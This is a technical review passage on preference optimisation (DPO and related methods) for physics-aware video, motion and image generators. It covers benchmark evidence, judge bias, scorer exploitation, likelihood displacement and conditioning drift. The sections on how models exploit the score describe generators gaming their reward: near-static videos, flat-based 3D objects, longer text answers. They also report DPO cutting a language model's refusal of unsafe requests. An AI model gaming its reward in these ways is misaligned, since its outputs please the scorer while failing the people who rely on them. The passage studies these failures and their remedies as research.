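If both constants are 1, the bound is $m$ times the ordinary DPO loss with a randomly drawn loser. Cai and colleagues report that the groupwise model raised the VideoPhy2 score from 14.6 to 15.6 percent before they added the judge's weights. This gain may come from more varied losers, since no update compares the whole group.

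Training changes only a small LoRA adapter, so switching the adapter off gives the reference model, and there is no need to store a second copy of the network. With the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1, this cut GPU memory use from 48.7 to 25.3 GB. The main run on the larger model took six days on eight H100 GPUs.

PhysHPO also uses real winners, selected from 433,523 videos, but adds comparisons at four levels of detail:

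- **Whole video.** The real clip competes with two generated ones. One is the most similar of three attempts at the same caption, and the other comes from a caption with some words masked.
- **Start and end states.** The loser is the real clip itself with its first and last two frames replaced.
- **Motion.** The real and generated clips compete as optical flow, which records how each part of the image moves but leaves out colour and texture.
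- **Text.** The video is the same real clip on both sides. The model should find it more likely under its own caption than under a caption edited to describe the generated clip.

The extra levels add more to the score than the basic comparison does. On VideoPhy, ordinary DPO with the same real winners raised CogVideoX's score from 39.6 to 41.3 percent, and the full method raised it to 45.9 percent. When Chen and colleagues removed the levels one after another, the score fell by 0.6 points for the second kind of generated loser, 1.7 for the start and end states, 1.5 for motion and 0.8 for text, though removing them in a different order might change these amounts. With HunyuanVideo as the base model, the full method raised the score from 33.4 to 41.6 percent.

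### Learning to recognise a camera

When the preferred clip is real footage, its physics is correct, but the model may not learn physics from the comparison. Real and generated clips also differ in camera shake, grain, compression, lighting and editing, and the loss rewards these differences too, as it does with SoPo's recorded motions.

The incidental differences may even be easier to learn than the physical ones. Suppose compression marks appear in all 17,000 real videos, while each physical mistake appears in a small fraction of the generated ones. Every update then pushes the model in the same direction on compression, but only occasional updates push it to keep a floating ball from sinking.

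Neither Cai and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report a direct test of this. PhyGDPO's comparison with supervised fine-tuning offers limited evidence. On the small Wan2.1 model, fine-tuning raised the VideoPhy2 score from 12.3 to 12.8 percent, while PhyGDPO reached 14.1 percent, so exposure to real footage alone doesn't explain the gain. But DPO amplifies any difference between preferred and rejected videos, including camera style, so the gain may not come from better physics.

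PhysHPO's design is better protected against differences in camera style. At the text level, both sides of a preference pair share one clip, so camera style cannot separate them, and at the start-and-end level it differs little. These two levels together contributed 2.5 of the 6.3 points gained, but they don't teach only physics. A model can also satisfy the text level by following captions more closely and the start-and-end level by avoiding abrupt cuts. Optical flow removes grain and colour but still shows camera shake.

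Two checks would take fairly little work. After training, a team could reverse real clips of one-way events, such as a glass shattering. Both versions have the same camera and compression, so a model that learned physics should assign a higher implicit reward to the forward version. The team could also train a control model on pairs whose generated clips contain no visible physical errors. If its benchmark score rises as much as the main model's, the improvement did not come from correcting physical errors.

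### How far the benchmark gains show learned physics

VideoPhy2 uses a vision-language model, VideoPhy2-AutoRater, to rate each video from 1 to 5 on how well it matches the text and how well it follows physical commonsense. A video passes if it scores at least 4 on both. PhyGDPO's published scores are consistent with a test set of 590 prompts, on which passes rose from 76 to 96. That is six more than Google's Veo 3.1 and seven more than OpenAI's Sora 2. PhyGDPO reports a 4.5-fold improvement on the hard actions, which corresponds to an increase from 2 passes to 9 out of 180.

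PhyGenBench covers 27 physical laws in mechanics, optics, heat and materials. Its standard procedure uses several models, including GPT-4o, to check whether the expected phenomenon appears, whether events happen in the right order and whether the result looks natural. PhyGDPO raised Wan2.1's score on this benchmark from 0.40 to 0.55, but VideoDPO, which has no special focus on physics, reached 0.54. The VideoDPO model appears to be built on the older VideoCrafter2, because its VideoPhy2 score is identical to that of the VideoCrafter2 version. When both methods used VideoCrafter2 as the base, PhyGDPO passed 14.3 percent of VideoPhy2 and VideoDPO passed 13.7 percent. Much of the benefit may therefore come from better video quality in general.

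PhysHPO's PhyGenBench result, an increase from 0.45 to 0.61, is not comparable with these numbers. Chen and colleagues scored both PhyGenBench and VideoPhy with VideoCon-Physics. They did not use it to choose their preference pairs, so it counts as a held-out scorer, but agreement between the two benchmarks is not independent confirmation because both use the same judge. PhyGDPO used VideoCon-Physics in training and a different judge for testing, but the same research group developed both judges, so they may miss the same errors.

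Cai and colleagues therefore rescored the VideoPhy2 videos with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pass rate rose from 41.2 percent for the base model to 55.3 percent for PhyGDPO, a larger gain than with the original judge, AutoRater. This is good evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on one judge. But the absolute scores are unreliable, since Gemini passed more than three times as many of the same videos as AutoRater did. The judges also ranked the models differently. AutoRater scored VideoDPO slightly above the base Wan2.1, while Gemini scored it 8 points below.

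Switching to another vision-language model as judge would not remove a bias that all such models share. If they equate "real" with "plausible", a generator that learned only to imitate camera footage would score higher with all of them. Human viewers are a better check. In PhyGDPO's study, 104 people chose which of two videos followed physical laws better, and PhyGDPO won 86.5 percent of comparisons with its base model, 67.3 percent with Sora 2 and 64.4 percent with Veo 3.1. The paper reports a margin of error of at most 2.4 points. But all seven published percentages match multiples of 1/104 to the last digit, which suggests that each participant cast one vote per rival. The margin for Veo 3.1 would then be about 9 points. The preference over the base model is clear with either margin, though some viewers may also have favoured realistic footage.

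The evidence that training reduced visible physical errors is therefore reasonably good for PhyGDPO, weaker for PhysHPO, and slight for PhysCorr and PhyDetEx. Whether any of the models learned a physical law is a separate question, and researchers could test this for a few laws without a judge. For example, if a fixed camera films a falling ball from the side, the distance the ball falls between frames should grow by the same amount each time. None of the four papers reports such a measurement.

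## How models exploit the score

In reinforcement learning, a model can exploit the reward directly, because training generates new samples and reinforces whichever ones score well. Offline DPO doesn't search for high-scoring samples this way, because all the scoring is done before training starts. The scorer's errors and omissions still affect the model, though, because the scores determine which samples are chosen as winners. The flat bases under TRELLIS's objects, for example, appeared during DPO training.

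### How a scoring error spreads

Suppose a team rates generated motions with a scorer that measures quality correctly, except that it adds one point to every motion in which the arms hang stiffly. True quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. Ten percent of the motions have stiff arms, and they are no better or worse than the rest. When a stiff-armed motion is paired with one of the others, it gets the higher score 76 percent of the time.

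DPO makes whatever the winners share more likely. If the model learns only this one difference, the loss is lowest when the log-ratio of stiff-armed motions exceeds that of the others by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.76}{0.24} = \frac{1.15}{\beta}.$$

With β = 1, the share of stiff-armed motions rises from 10 to 26 percent, and with β = 0.5 it rises to 53 percent.

Repeated rounds of sampling and labelling can compound the error. If the team replaces the reference model after each round, the share at β = 1 goes from 26 to 53 and then to 78 percent. Three such rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by three. If the team keeps the original reference, the optimum stays at 26 percent however many rounds it runs. Both results assume that the error stays at one point, but it may grow because each round gives the scorer samples further from those it was built for.

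Researchers disagree on whether to call this exploitation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) treats over-optimisation in DPO as overfitting to the dataset, since no reward model rates new outputs during training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, say that DPO, like reinforcement learning, pushes models towards outputs whose flaws the scorer misses. The overfitting account fits DPO on a fixed set of human choices, but it fits less well when an automatic scorer chooses the preferred outputs, and least well in online DPO, where the scorer keeps rating new ones.

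### Omissions, unfamiliar samples and simulator flaws

A score can be correct and still omit something that matters. A more accurate stability test would still pass TRELLIS's flat-based objects. Wang and colleagues describe scoring as compression, in which very different outputs get the same number. PhysMoDPO's sliding score, for example, counts only feet below 5 centimetres, so a foot that glides along at 6 centimetres gets the same score as one that steps properly. The team has to add a score for what is missing.

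A learned scorer can also be wrong about samples unlike its training data. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), exploitation often occurs where the reward model is most uncertain. A scorer trained only on ordinary videos has no basis for rating a strange new artefact, but it still returns a score, which may be high. Labelling more of the new samples can correct this.

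Simulators also have flaws, even though they have no training data. Many check for contact at fixed intervals. At 100 checks per second, a foot moving at 4 metres per second travels 4 centimetres between checks and can end up inside the floor. The simulator then pushes it out, perhaps with a force that no real floor would exert. If that push keeps the body upright, the simulator will wrongly favour motions with a hard stamp in some pairs. Halving the interval should change the scores of these motions much more than the scores of ordinary ones.

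### CoRe: rising reward, falling motion

*CoRe*, from September 2026, measured what happens when a generator moves away from the samples its scorer was trained on. The researchers trained a reward model on preference pairs to rate partly denoised videos, froze it, and used the gradient of its score to train the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1 generator. When the loss had no other term, the reward came close to 0.95 within about 20 updates, but the videos blurred by update 15, showed grid-like patterns by update 24 and collapsed by update 100.

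A supervised term on real videos slowed the decline but did not stop it:

| Updates | Reward | Motion (dynamic degree) | Image quality | Subject consistency | Score of real videos | Score of generated videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 | 0.551 | 0.666 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 | 0.554 | 0.753 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 | 0.540 | 0.781 |

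The motion figures correspond to 49, 39 and 20 moving clips out of 72. Subject consistency improved because a subject changes little in a still clip. The generated videos also became more alike. The last two columns show that the reward model rated generated videos above real ones before the first update, which was an early warning.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper reports a fixed-reward run in which motion had hardly changed after 500 updates but image quality had dropped to 60.0. It also shows a training curve with the supervised term in which the reward has no clear upward trend. The paper doesn't reconcile these results. Quality fell in all the measured runs with a frozen reward model, but the runs differed in which aspect of quality fell and how fast.

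The collapse would probably be slower under DPO, which learns only from the order of two finished samples instead of following the scorer's gradient. Within one offline round, the scorer also never rates the outputs that training has changed. But a frozen scorer is still unreliable under DPO once a team uses it to label a second round. If the scorer gives near-static clips the highest ratings, those clips become the winners, whatever the training method.

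### A KL penalty slows exploitation

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, May 2026) tested the usual safeguard, a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, by training image generators using PPO with and without it. The penalty slowed the rise in reward. But when runs with and without it reached similar rewards, their images had similar faults, such as recurring styles and missing backgrounds. The paper bases this finding on inspection of the images and gives no measurements for it.

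DPO should be open to the same exploitation as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because both methods aim at the same ideal model, in which the starting model's probability for each output is multiplied by $\exp(s/\beta)$, where $s$ is the score. Two outputs with equal scores get the same boost, even if one score is wrong. A larger $\beta$ reduces both real and false gains. The exploitation may appear at a different point in training, since DPO has no explicit KL penalty on fresh samples.

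*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative offline DPO training makes reasoning models exploit the score more when they later train online.

A penalty delays exploitation, so comparing methods after the same number of updates favours those that learn slowly. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing image generators at the same value of the trained score and then rating them on 12 other measures. The experiments use reinforcement learning, but the same comparison works for DPO runs with different values of β.

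### Over-optimisation curves for DPO

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) established the standard overoptimisation experiment for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of several samples. A fixed "gold" reward model replaces human judgement and labels the training data for a second reward model. The researchers then optimise against the second model and track the gold model's score.

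In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in DPO and two related losses, IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) and SLiC. They trained language models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved away from the reference model, quality rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately.

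The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

Here $R$ is the gain in quality, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. A quadratic curve in $d$ fits about as well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact formula.

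The DPO loss and the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly both had little relation to the quality of its summaries, so these training statistics were not useful warning signs.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss, which does not determine how much probability a model gives to unrated answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model gives A and B equal probability. The data contain one pair in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B remain equally likely. A model can reach this minimum by splitting its probability evenly between A and B, or by putting nearly all of it on C, which nobody has rated, and splitting the rest evenly. A diffusion model's loss leaves unrated outputs similarly unconstrained, because it measures denoising errors only on the recorded winners and losers.

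Later work found the same pattern. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes such humped curves as common among methods in this family. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with β = 0.01. Its quality peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then declined, even with an added supervised term.

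In the summarisation test by Nguyen and colleagues, the model's score declined on the same gold reward model that had labelled its training pairs. The decline therefore can't come from labelling errors, and it isn't reward exploitation in the strict sense, which would have raised the score. Rating fresh outputs with the training scorer helps to distinguish this kind of decline from exploitation. If the score falls, the model has trained too long or moved too far from its starting point. If it rises while people find the outputs worse, the model is exploiting the scorer.

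Their explanation concerns the way DPO restrains the model. Write $\rho$ for the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. Near the start of training, the loss is approximately

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\rho + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\rho^2.$$

The middle term widens the gap, and the last term, which is squared, limits it. If the pairs come from the model being trained, the squared term has the same gradient as a KL penalty. Offline pairs come from an older model, so the squared term restrains the new model less and less as it moves away from the older one.

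In DPO experiments on text, the closest thing to reward exploitation is growing answer length. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO models kept writing longer answers after they had stopped improving. In their own tests, length explained more of the implicit reward in small models than in large ones. They suspect that a model with limited capacity relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred answers from rejected ones. For physical outputs, the equivalent could be total movement, object width or frame-to-frame similarity.

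By contrast, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports no consistent sign of exploitation in iterated DPO against a specific reward model. Scores on mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness tests stayed largely stable, though such tests can miss a fault that affects only style or length.

### Warning signs

Researchers have described the signs of exploitation in most detail for images. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) lists over-saturated colours, exaggerated features and unnatural layouts, and Yan and colleagues add repeated structures and over-amplified detail. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), Liu, Yang and colleagues saw extra objects and a drifting style after long training. All of these signs come from methods other than DPO. In the table, the flat bases come from DPO, and the detours are an expected fault that nobody has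 yet reported.

| Output | What to look for | What to measure before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 3D objects | Flat bases, pads, thicker feet | Area near the ground |
| Human and robot motion | Standing still, small or slow movements, motion smoother than recordings | Joint speeds and range of movement |
| Robot arm paths | Long detours around obstacles | Path length and duration |
| Video | Near-static clips, blur, grid patterns, clips that look alike | Motion, alongside consistency |
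| Images | Over-saturated colours, recurring styles, missing backgrounds, repeated or extra objects | Variety across prompts and across samples |

### Several scores

Training a model to raise one score can lower others. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator only on CLIP, which rates how well an image matches its text. After 400 updates, the CLIP score had risen 7.27 percent, while two measures of human preference had fallen 2.78 and 4.38 percent. CLIP matched people's choices in only 60 percent of comparisons, compared with 88 percent for the best scorer they tested.

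Training on several scores helps if they have different faults. When Liang and colleagues trained only on GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects are present and correctly arranged, the backgrounds often disappeared. Adding a human-preference score brought back richer scenes. This reduced and delayed exploitation but did not eliminate it, and it slowed progress on the main target. After the same number of updates, the Stable Diffusion 3.5 generator reached 0.976 on GenEval when trained on that score alone and 0.924 when trained on it together with two others.

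An average score can improve even when some outputs get worse. Ba and colleagues therefore report the share of outputs that beat the original model's on every score. Their method reached 48 percent with two scores and 17 percent with four. If the scores were independent and training had no effect, the shares would be 25 and 6 percent. Their method uses reward gradients, but the measure works for any training method. Within DPO, PhysMoDPO's dominance rule is still the best physical evidence for combining scores.

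### Updating the scorer

CoRe updates its reward model 10 times for each generator update. The reward model learns to rate good real videos above both the generator's latest samples and real videos with faults such as missing motion. Without the faulty real videos, it could learn only to tell real videos from generated ones.

Updating the scorer was not enough by itself. In one run without the method's other safeguards, the motion measure rose from 68 to 90, then fell to 19 by update 750. With the full method, it was 87 after 600 updates according to the main results, although the appendix lists 82 and 85 for the two runs at that point. The survey by Wang and colleagues warns that a model and a scorer that adapt to each other can end up with the same blind spots.

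Before each round of iterated DPO, a team could collect new human labels on the current model's outputs, refit the scorer and then form pairs. This only helps with learned scorers. It cannot add a missing score or fix a simulator.

### Early stopping and fewer rounds

Early stopping has the most consistent support, although much of the evidence comes from text and from other training methods. In the CLIP experiment, the trained score had risen 3.4 percent by update 200, while both preference measures had fallen by less than 0.1 percent. Nearly all of their decline came in the second half of training. Liu and colleagues found no obvious exploitation in a run of 150 updates, in which a held-out score rose along with the trained one.

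The stopping point has to come from rating generated outputs, since the DPO loss keeps falling after quality has peaked. Nguyen and colleagues offer a partly automatic alternative. They multiply each pair's loss by

$$w = \min\big(e^{h^w + h^l},\, \epsilon\big),$$

where $h^w$ and $h^l$ are the log-ratios of winner and loser and $\epsilon$ is an upper limit. (The printed formula has a maximum in place of the minimum, which contradicts the text.) Once the model has become unlikely to produce either output, the pair stops counting. With a weak penalty, this ended the movement away from the reference before quality fell. In a dialogue test judged by GPT-4, the method won 74.0 percent of comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers, against 71.1 percent for DPO. A diffusion model would have to estimate these weights from denoising errors, and the paper tests only language models.

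The case for limiting rounds is weaker. PhysMoDPO still improved in its third round. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality*, models that reused the same data while updating the reference did worse than models that got improved data each round. Fresh pairs correct the model's current mistakes, but they can also reinforce the scorer's biases. Keeping the original reference limits the accumulation in the stiff-arm example and still allows fresh pairs. A team that replaces the reference should inspect the winners after every round.

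### Margins between winner and loser

A target margin in the loss gives training a finite optimum, even when the scorer always favours the same kind of output. IPO replaces the DPO loss with $(\beta\rho - 1)^2$, which is lowest when $\beta\rho$ equals 1. In the 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, models trained with IPO stayed closer to the reference model and deteriorated less than those trained with DPO, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. In the stiff-arm example with β = 1, IPO would raise the share of stiff-armed motions to 16 percent instead of 26, but the model would also learn less about genuine quality from the same pairs.

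CoRe provides related evidence from a method other than DPO. One version of its generator had a fixed target score of 0.9. It never reached that target, so the reward loss pushed it at every update. In another version, the reward loss stopped pushing once a generated video scored as high as a matching real one. After 100 updates from the same starting point, the motion measure was 56.9 with the fixed target and 69.4 with the relative one.

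A margin can also be used to select pairs. NeurRAFT, for example, skipped pairs of paths whose clearances differed by less than a centimetre. This works well against random errors. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the scorer's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 15 percent of pairs have the wrong winner. Keeping only pairs whose scores differ by more than 1 retains roughly half of the pairs, and only about 3 percent of those kept have the wrong winner.

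The same rule amplifies a systematic error. In the stiff-arm example, a minimum difference of 1 raises the stiff-armed motions' share of wins from 76 to 86 percent, because their extra point helps them clear the threshold. A team should therefore check what the remaining winners have in common before raising the minimum difference.

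## Drift from the conditioning and loss of quality

Exploitation starts with a wrong or incomplete score, but DPO can damage a model even when the physical score is perfect, because the loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser. The outputs may lose quality, such as by showing blur or jitter that none of the training samples had. They may also stop following the input text, image or target path, which is called conditioning drift.

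### Two models with the same loss

The worked example of the diffusion loss ended with errors of 0.098 on the winner and 0.104 on the loser, and a loss of 0.049. Now suppose that the update had brought them to 0.103 and 0.109 instead, with the same combined factor of 500:

$$-500 \times \big[(0.103 - 0.100) - (0.109 - 0.100)\big] = -500 \times (-0.006) = 3.0.$$

The loss is again 0.049, but this model denoises the winner worse than the reference model does. The table lists each sample's implicit reward, which is 500 times the drop in the sample's denoising error since training began.

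| | Winner's error | Loser's error | Winner's implicit reward | Loser's implicit reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Model A | 0.098 | 0.104 | +1.0 | −2.0 | 0.049 |
| Model B | 0.103 | 0.109 | −1.5 | −4.5 | 0.049 |

A team that logs only the loss or the gap can't tell A from B. The DPO code already computes the winner's error under both models, so logging the difference between the two errors requires no extra model evaluations. Kang and colleagues use a similar difference, measured on a few winning images from each batch, to decide when to freeze their moving reference model.

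Training can easily end up at B. A model that already denoises the winner well has little room to improve on it, while the loser's error has no upper limit. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), on a flow-matching image generator, describes plain DPO increasing the error on rejected images this way. It calls this reward hacking, but what rises is the model's own margin between winner and loser, not an outside score.

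### Why winners become less likely

Researchers had already seen this in language models, where one can compute a response's probability exactly. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the winners falls along with the preference loss. They call the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the winner and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

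In one experiment, three language models were trained to prefer one single-word answer to another on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" became more likely. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became more likely.

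Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many samples or tokens, and the fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues found it with one prompt and one-token answers, and also in models without prior fine-tuning, so none of these causes is necessary. They attribute it to similarity between the two answers. DPO moves the model along the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, and whatever the two have in common largely cancels out. "No" and "Never" are both refusals, so training the model to prefer one over the other does little to reinforce refusal and can make "Yes" more likely.

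In a test with longer answers, DPO training meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Removing the preference pairs whose two responses were most similar, as measured by the model's internal representations, prevented the drop and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss.

The effect of similarity shows up in the arithmetic of a single update. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the winner's and the loser's denoising errors. A small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the first error and raises the second, with weight $\lambda$ on the loser, changes the winner's error by approximately

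$$\Delta e^w \approx -\eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \lambda\, g_w \cdot g_l\big).$$

Ordinary DPO has $\lambda = 1$. If $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 5$, the bracket is −1 and the winner's error rises. This happens only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the loser's is longer. The loser's gradient tends to lengthen during training as the loser's error rises, because the gradient of a squared error grows with the error. *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (2026), on video generation, adds that a pretrained model usually fits the winner well already, which makes the winner's gradient short.

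*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that winner and loser gradients pointed partly the same way in 71.4 percent of the pairs in a test set from UltraFeedback, a widely used text preference dataset. In one UltraFeedback pair, the winner and loser are the same one-word answer. Physical pairs may be just as similar, for example when two motions differ only in a slipping foot.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves that one gradient step raises a sample's probability if the share of its comparisons that it wins in the data is larger than the average chance of winning that the current model gives it. The step lowers the probability if that share is smaller.

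Before training, the model gives every sample a 50 percent chance of winning a comparison. A motion that wins 6 of its 10 comparisons should therefore become more likely until the model gives it a 60 percent chance of winning. A motion that wins 3 of 10 should become less likely from the start, even though it is the winner in three pairs. Because this drop is expected, a team should check for displacement on samples that win nearly all of their comparisons.

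According to the theorem, a sample that always wins should never lose probability. In the paper's experiments this held for a dataset with one pair, but with many pairs, many of the winners became less likely. The paper attributes the difference to related responses, which share parameters, so that an update for one pair also changes the probabilities in others. The theorem leaves out this interaction. (Razin and colleagues saw winners fall even with one pair, but over a longer run and after fine-tuning had already brought many of them close to a probability of 1.)

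*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains displacement differently, as something that can be a by-product of useful learning. The explanation depends on the ratio between the target model's probabilities and the reference model's. If this ratio is high for only a few outputs, training concentrates probability on them. If it is spread over many, training flattens the distribution, and outputs that were already likely, including many winners, lose probability. In the paper's experiments, flattening seemed important for following general instructions, and concentration for answering factual questions. A falling winner probability is therefore a reason to inspect the outputs, but it doesn't prove that they got worse.

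### Measurements in diffusion models

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, tracked the errors on winners and losers while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic with Diffusion-DPO. The gap between the errors widened as intended, but both errors rose. Over long runs, preference scores first improved and then levelled off or fell, and the images developed saturated colours and texture faults.

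The displacement did not harm image quality at first. After 2,000 updates, the model's images still beat the original model's in 67 percent of comparisons, averaged over five automatic scorers. The rising error was therefore an early sign of the later decline.

When a diffusion model assigns less probability to some outputs, the lost probability can also go to outputs unlike any in the training data. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) shows this with points on a curve made of two semicircles, where points on the right are always preferred to points on the left. Models trained with DPO, KTO and a third method, InPO, drifted off the curve. In motion generation, the equivalent would be poses that no real body takes, though a two-dimensional toy example can't show how often that happens.

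Fu and colleagues' remedy, Diffusion-SDPO, limits the loser's weight $\lambda$ so that the winner's error should not rise. In the example above, any weight up to 4/5 is safe. Computing the exact limit requires the full gradients of a very large network, so they use the error vectors instead. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the predicted noise minus the true noise on the winner and the loser, the weight is

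$$\lambda_{\mathrm{safe}} = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|r_w\|^2}{r_w \cdot r_l},$$

limited to between 0 and 1. If the two vectors don't point in similar directions, the loser keeps its full weight. The constant $\mu$ is a safety margin. If the ratio is 0.8, the loser's weight is 0.32 with μ = 0.6 and 0.08 with μ = 0.9. Fu and colleagues recommend raising μ if the winner's error drifts upwards and lowering it if the gap stops growing.

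The safeguard increased the time per update from 183 to 184 seconds. The version with full gradients took 314 seconds and gave almost the same scores. The table shows results on a set of test prompts, with ImageReward as the preference score and CLIP as the measure of text match.

| Training | ImageReward, SD 1.5 | CLIP, SD 1.5 | ImageReward, SDXL | CLIP, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | 0.348 | 0.90 | 0.385 |
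| Fine-tuning on winners | 0.66 | 0.359 | 0.85 | 0.381 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.17 | 0.355 | 1.02 | 0.384 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.62 | 0.360 | 1.03 | 0.388 |

The large gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is weak evidence that the losing images help. With μ = 0.9, they have so little weight that training is close to fine-tuning on the winning images, which scored about as well. The SDXL results are better evidence for the method, because fine-tuning made that model worse while the safeguarded version beat both fine-tuning and Diffusion-DPO, though it beat Diffusion-DPO only by a small margin.

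The guarantee also holds only for small steps, and the error vectors it relies on are approximations of the gradients. The derivation considers one pair at a time, but each update in these experiments combined 2,048 pairs, so a winner's error can still rise because of the other pairs. This method uses the same noise for both samples in a pair. Drawing separate noise for each, as *DSO* does, would probably make the error vectors less similar and the safeguard less active.

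### How a model stops following its input

Both outputs in a pair share one input, so by Bayes' rule the quantity that DPO increases splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p(x^w \mid c)}{p(x^l \mid c)} = \log\frac{p(x^w)}{p(x^l)} + \log\frac{p(c \mid x^w)}{p(c \mid x^l)}.$$

The total depends on how plausible the two motions are without an instruction and on how clearly each one shows the instruction $c$. A model can increase the total through plausibility alone, by making stable motions more likely regardless of the instruction. Training on a pair improves faithfulness only if one output follows the input better than the other and the scorer detects the difference. If both follow it equally well, faithfulness cancels out when they are compared.

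Suppose the text asks for a person who walks forward and then turns around. Half of the generator's motions do both, and the other half only walk. Turning is harder, so the tracking controller can follow 90 percent of the walk-only motions but only 60 percent of the complete ones. The simulator labels every motion correctly, and each pair has one motion that passes and one that fails.

When a pair contains one motion of each kind, the two possible results have these probabilities:

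- The walk-only motion passes and the complete one fails: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.
- The complete motion passes and the walk-only one fails: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

The walk-only motion therefore wins six of every seven mixed pairs. If the model learns only this difference, the optimum with β = 1 makes the odds of a walk-only motion six times as high, and the share of complete motions falls from 50 to 14 percent. But the share of motions that the controller can follow rises from 75 to 86 percent, so the training would look successful to someone who checked only the physical score.

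Now the team adds a text score and accepts a pair only if the winner is better on both. Let $p$ be the chance that the text scorer ranks a complete motion above a walk-only one, independently of the simulator's result. The complete motion wins the majority of the accepted mixed pairs only if

$$0.06\,p > 0.36\,(1-p), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \tfrac{6}{7} \approx 86\%.$$

With a scorer that is right 80 percent of the time, the walk-only motion still wins 60 percent of these pairs. A scorer that can't detect the turn discards half of the pairs and leaves the bias unchanged. The required accuracy depends on how much harder the complete motion is, which a team can estimate by running a few dozen motions of each kind through the simulator before training.

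Image generators can also gain on preference scores while matching the prompt less well. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* compared several trained versions of SDXL with the original on 424 prompts. SPO, a method for improving aesthetics that trains its own reward models, won 96.0 percent of comparisons on HPSv3, a human-preference score, but only 33.3 percent on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Diffusion-DPO, trained on the same preference data, won 61.6 percent on CLIP.

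The choice of data therefore doesn't explain SPO's low figure. SPO's reward models may have favoured appearance over text match, but the paper doesn't test this. CLIP scores also often differ from human judgements and may be lower for images in an unusual style, so the low figure is a warning sign but doesn't prove that the images failed to match their prompts. For physical objectives, the closest measurement comes from PhysMoDPO's run without a supervised term, in which the controlled joints moved further from their targets.

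### Remedies and what they cost

Some remedies keep the winners likely, while others make sure that the winners follow the input. A model may need both.

| Remedy | Extra cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised term on winners | Almost none, since DPO already computes the winner's error | Copies winners that ignore the input |
| Mixing in original data | Another network pass per added sample; access to the data | May bring back infeasible outputs |
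| Faithfulness score | A rating for every candidate; fewer usable pairs | Details that the scorer misses |
| Limit on the loser's gradient | Under 1 percent more time in Diffusion-SDPO | Winners that ignore the input |
| Training fewer layers | None; it saves memory | Slow drift over long runs |
| Guidance at sampling | Two or three networks per denoising step instead of one | Has no tests on physical objectives |

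In the equal-loss example, even a small supervised term favours model A, because A has the lower error on the winner. The term may still fail to prevent damage when the winner and loser are nearly identical, as FlowPRO's robot experiments suggest. It also does not help in the example where the motion should turn around. Sixty percent of the motions that pass the simulator in that example only walk, so fine-tuning on them would raise the walk-only share from 50 to 60 percent.

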